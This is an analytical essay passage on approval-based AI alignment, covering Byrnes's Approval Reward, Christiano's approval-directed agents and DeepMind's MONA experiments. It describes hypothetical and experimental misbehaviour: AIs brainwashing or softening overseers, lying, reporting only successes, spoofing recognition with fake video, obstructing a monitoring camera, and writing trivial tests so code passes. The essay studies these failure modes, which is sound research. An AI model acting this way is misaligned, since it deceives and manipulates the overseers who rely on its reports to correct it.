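An AI with a human-like drive might also value praise less when it has little regard for the person giving it. If regard for someone depends on how much is at stake in dealing with them, as Byrnes thinks, a superintelligence in complete control would have little regard for anyone, so praise from its brainwashed fans might hardly please it.

This inference is not very reassuring, because the AI would care just as little about disapproval from people it had not brainwashed. Programmers could instead fix its regard for people at a high level. The AI would then keep caring about powerless people, but it would also give full weight to praise from its brainwashed fans.

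Byrnes himself replies that Approval Reward also produces pride in one's virtues, which does not work like a goal to be maximised. For example, nobody can brainwash a cartoon character, so someone who wants to impress it has no reason to seek power over it.

The pessimist objects that people are honest because they fear getting caught, and a superintelligence could often be sure that its lies wouldn't be discovered. Byrnes admits that he imagines being caught when he is tempted to lie. But this happens even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and he is hardly bothered by annoying people with an opinion he is confident about. He concludes that he mainly fears failing to be honest and correct, which are part of how he sees himself. Even if so, confidence in being right may include some expectation that one's peers will eventually agree, as one reader of *Notes* suspected.

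The pessimist's next objection is that pride may need occasional contact with people who can really approve or disapprove. People can start to behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held considerable power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes grants that Lee's power was not absolute, so the example is weak evidence about an AI that might have absolute power.

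A commenter on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”* objected that if an imagined judge approves of the wrong things, nothing corrects the judge. The commenter also suggested that people may do good partly because their intelligence is limited, and that developers could easily remove this limit from an AI. Finally, the commenter couldn't think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy who was motivated mainly by imaginary or historical approvers. Byrnes replied that he needs only a few examples of people who sometimes act on their self-image even when those they care about most will despise them for it, because these examples prove that a brain can work that way.

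Byrnes describes a dilemma that makes correction difficult. If the AI keeps learning from someone's judgements of what is honest, new technology will eventually produce situations in which those judgements no longer match what the designers meant by honesty. If the AI stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will keep changing until its old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes tentatively prefers that the AI keep learning.

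This choice has an awkward consequence for audience selection that he doesn't spell out. If the AI's imagined Hugh keeps learning from the real Hugh, making the real one more lenient will eventually make the imagined one more lenient too. The imagined Hugh would condemn an obvious plan to brainwash the real one, but might not notice a gradual change. If he objected only to increases in leniency of more than 1%, a hundred successive increases of exactly 1% would make him about 2.7 times as lenient.

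Byrnes discusses a similar worry about an AI that slowly shifts society's norms while always obeying the current ones. The optimist replies that an AI that cared about virtue would notice the pattern and object to it. On this view, human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single superintelligence could plan ahead. The pessimist answers that the AI might care more about behaving well now than about where that behaviour led. Byrnes thinks this failure is possible but not inevitable. He also concludes that virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in a certain way.

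### Where an AI's virtues would come from

Byrnes contrasts two ways someone called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" way, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire wine connoisseurs, so he becomes one. In the "desire-first" way, Bob loves wine, and this gradually becomes part of how he sees himself.

Byrnes distrusts the person-first way of making an AI honest. Suppose the AI wants Hugh's approval, and Hugh prizes honesty. The AI is honest 90 times, and Hugh approves. It misleads him another ten times, and he approves because he doesn't realise. The goal "be honest" fits 90 of these 100 rewards, while "seem honest to Hugh" fits them all. Byrnes argues that seeming honest is also easier to learn, because the AI is always learning to predict Hugh's immediate reaction, and how it comes across to him helps predict that.

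The programmers might stop this learning early, before the AI discovers that deception works, but Byrnes doubts that the AI would develop real honesty before then. He expects the person-first way to produce an AI that has an ordinary desire for status and is willing to lie, cheat and steal for approval.

When the desire comes first, Bob finds wine exciting, so he comes to admire people who talk enthusiastically about it. Approval Reward then makes him proud to be the kind of person they would admire. Byrnes hopes to use the same process with an AI that hates feeling confused and enjoys understanding things. It might come to admire clear and honest thinkers, and take pride in sharing true insights. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd".

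Bob's case also involves choosing an audience, although Byrnes doesn't describe it that way. Bob gives more weight to the approval of people who share his tastes, just as someone might leave friends who find model railways dull. Whether this is harmful depends on the taste. An AI that admired people for exposing its confusions would be choosing judges who can tell when it is confused. If it admired anyone who made it feel that it understood, a smooth talker with a false theory could win its admiration as easily as someone with a correct one.

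Byrnes himself calls the plan convoluted and is unsure how part of it works in people. He once thought that people enjoy sharing their interests because they wrongly assume others will find them just as exciting, but a clever AI would soon stop making that mistake. He now suspects that the pleasure comes from interference between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others, which might last in such an AI. The plan is his favourite, though he expects it to fail, and he admits that he may like it because it would produce an AI with a temperament like his own.

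### Fixing whose approval counts

Parents can do little when their teenagers admire people they dislike, as often happens, but Byrnes thinks AI designers would have more control. They could use ordinary video-recognition software to pick out particular people and let only those people's approval trigger the reward. He still wants the approval to come from real people, because the AI is supposed to share its insights with them and because caring about their approval can bring good motives, such as respect for democratic fairness.

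Even after Hugh is chosen as the approver, the AI can get his approval in different ways. It could do Hugh favours to win him over, or report its eight successes and leave out its twelve failures. It might even satisfy the recognition software without Hugh, by showing it a convincing video of him looking pleased. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) describes a similar trick, in which an AI learns from examples to recognise when it has built a bridge, and then plays a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Trainers can label such tricks as failures, but they can't think of them all in advance.

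A powerful AI might also rewrite itself or build a successor with a different approver. Byrnes guesses that an AI built to his plans would want to keep its motives, but says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

In the 2010s, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed agent", which takes whichever action it expects a human overseer to rate most highly. Demski explains how this differs from maximising approval. An agent that tries to maximise a reward has a motive to tamper with whatever produces the reward. One remedy is to have it judge plans by its present goals, because a plan to rewrite those goals will usually score badly. But if the goals depend on what a person likes, the agent may still manipulate that person. An approval-directed agent therefore consults the overseer's present judgement of each action, and an overseer who has not been brainwashed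 would presumably rate brainwashing poorly.

Christiano gives an example of why an agent may have no reason to soften its overseer. Suppose one action would make the overseer raise every rating by 0.2, but the overseer, softened or not, always rates another action 0.1 higher than that one. An agent that wanted the highest possible rating would soften the overseer and get a rating 0.1 higher than the other action would have earned. An approval-directed agent would take the other action, because it compares how the same overseer would rate both. The overseer's leniency, *b* in the formula for approval, is the same for both actions and cancels out.

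Demski and Byrnes both discuss two problems that the proposal leaves unsolved. An AI considers far too many plans for a person to check, so it has to rely on a learned model of the overseer, which may be wrong. The AI may also be less capable than an agent that plans freely, because the overseer cannot judge an idea they don't understand.

Christiano would let the agent change its overseer if the current one approved. People could then appoint a wiser overseer, but a persuasive agent might also talk them into appointing a more lenient one.

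Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods could produce a powerful AI, but in *"Act-based approval-directed agents"* he tries to rescue the basic idea. In his version, an imagined Hugh takes the overseer's place, and the AI feels his approval as pride. This protection is less strict because pride is only one of the AI's motives, whereas Christiano's agent always takes the action with the highest expected rating. Byrnes accepts that someone might trick a friend they admire if their other motives were strong enough. His version also requires the AI to admire Hugh, while Christiano's agent only has to predict him.

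Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a related method at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (2025). They trained an agent to seek only its immediate reward, which included an overseer's estimate of how useful each action would be later. In one simple game, an agent with ordinary training learned to obstruct the camera that monitored its score, then score twice with blocks that should have counted once. Their method prevented this because the agent gained nothing from obstructing the camera now to get a better score later.

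Farquhar and colleagues warn that their agent can still benefit from misleading a rater about the action they are rating, or from saying what a user wants to hear. The method therefore removes the reward for making Hugh more lenient today to get better ratings tomorrow, but leaves the reward for showing him only favourable facts today. It also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer can't understand.

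The protection can fail if the overseer bases approval on how the agent's actions turned out, since the agent may then benefit from earlier tricks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) treats how to build the approver as the central issue and sets up comparisons between a perfect overseer and ones that are noisy, mistaken or learned from data.

### Approvers that an AI could create

An AI may be able to make a lenient judge instead of finding one. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a programming task and then write a program to pass them. The model was rewarded first for writing correct tests and later for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program could pass. Its scores rose, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with the MONA method produced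 lower scores but much better programs.

Those tests were incapable of admiration, so the experiment doesn't show what an AI with a drive for approval would do. Such an AI might try to satisfy the drive by creating other AIs that admired it. Whether this worked would depend on what its reward function treated as a person.

In Byrnes's theory, people extend their innate detectors for other people to some things and not others. He worries that an AI that extended them too little might be indifferent to people, while one that extended them too far might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. If the AI sought approval, extending them too far would also let it count admirers that had no real opinion of it.

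Byrnes proposes giving an AGI similar detectors, using ordinary machine learning. A detector that responds to faces and speech might well respond to an animated character that has both, so the AI could surround itself with artificial fans. People may once have done something comparable. Byrnes speculates that before roughly 1300–800 BC, realistic images seemed alive to adults in the Near East, who fed and dressed statues of their gods and took the statues to visit one another.

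A commenter on *"Act-based approval-directed agents"* asked what would happen if an AI sought approval from a collective of its own copies instead of from people, and the collective's values drifted. The copies' combined approval might outweigh Hugh's even if the AI had very little regard for each copy. If its regard is 0.9 for Hugh and only 0.00001 for a copy, full approval from a million copies is worth 10, compared with 0.9 from Hugh. This assumes that approval adds up across admirers, as it seems to when people enjoy fame.

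Copies of an AI would not necessarily be lenient, and an AI that disliked being confused might make some to find its mistakes. But tests of panels of AI judges suggest that similar models often make the same errors, so the copies could sincerely approve of flawed work because none of them could see its flaws.

Designers could exclude copies by counting only the reactions of people whom the system had reliably identified as human. The AI could still try to make those people easier to please. The detector would also be hard to set correctly. If it were strict enough to reject every convincing animated face, it might also reject a real person on a poor video call, and the AI would then have no reason to mind that person's disapproval.
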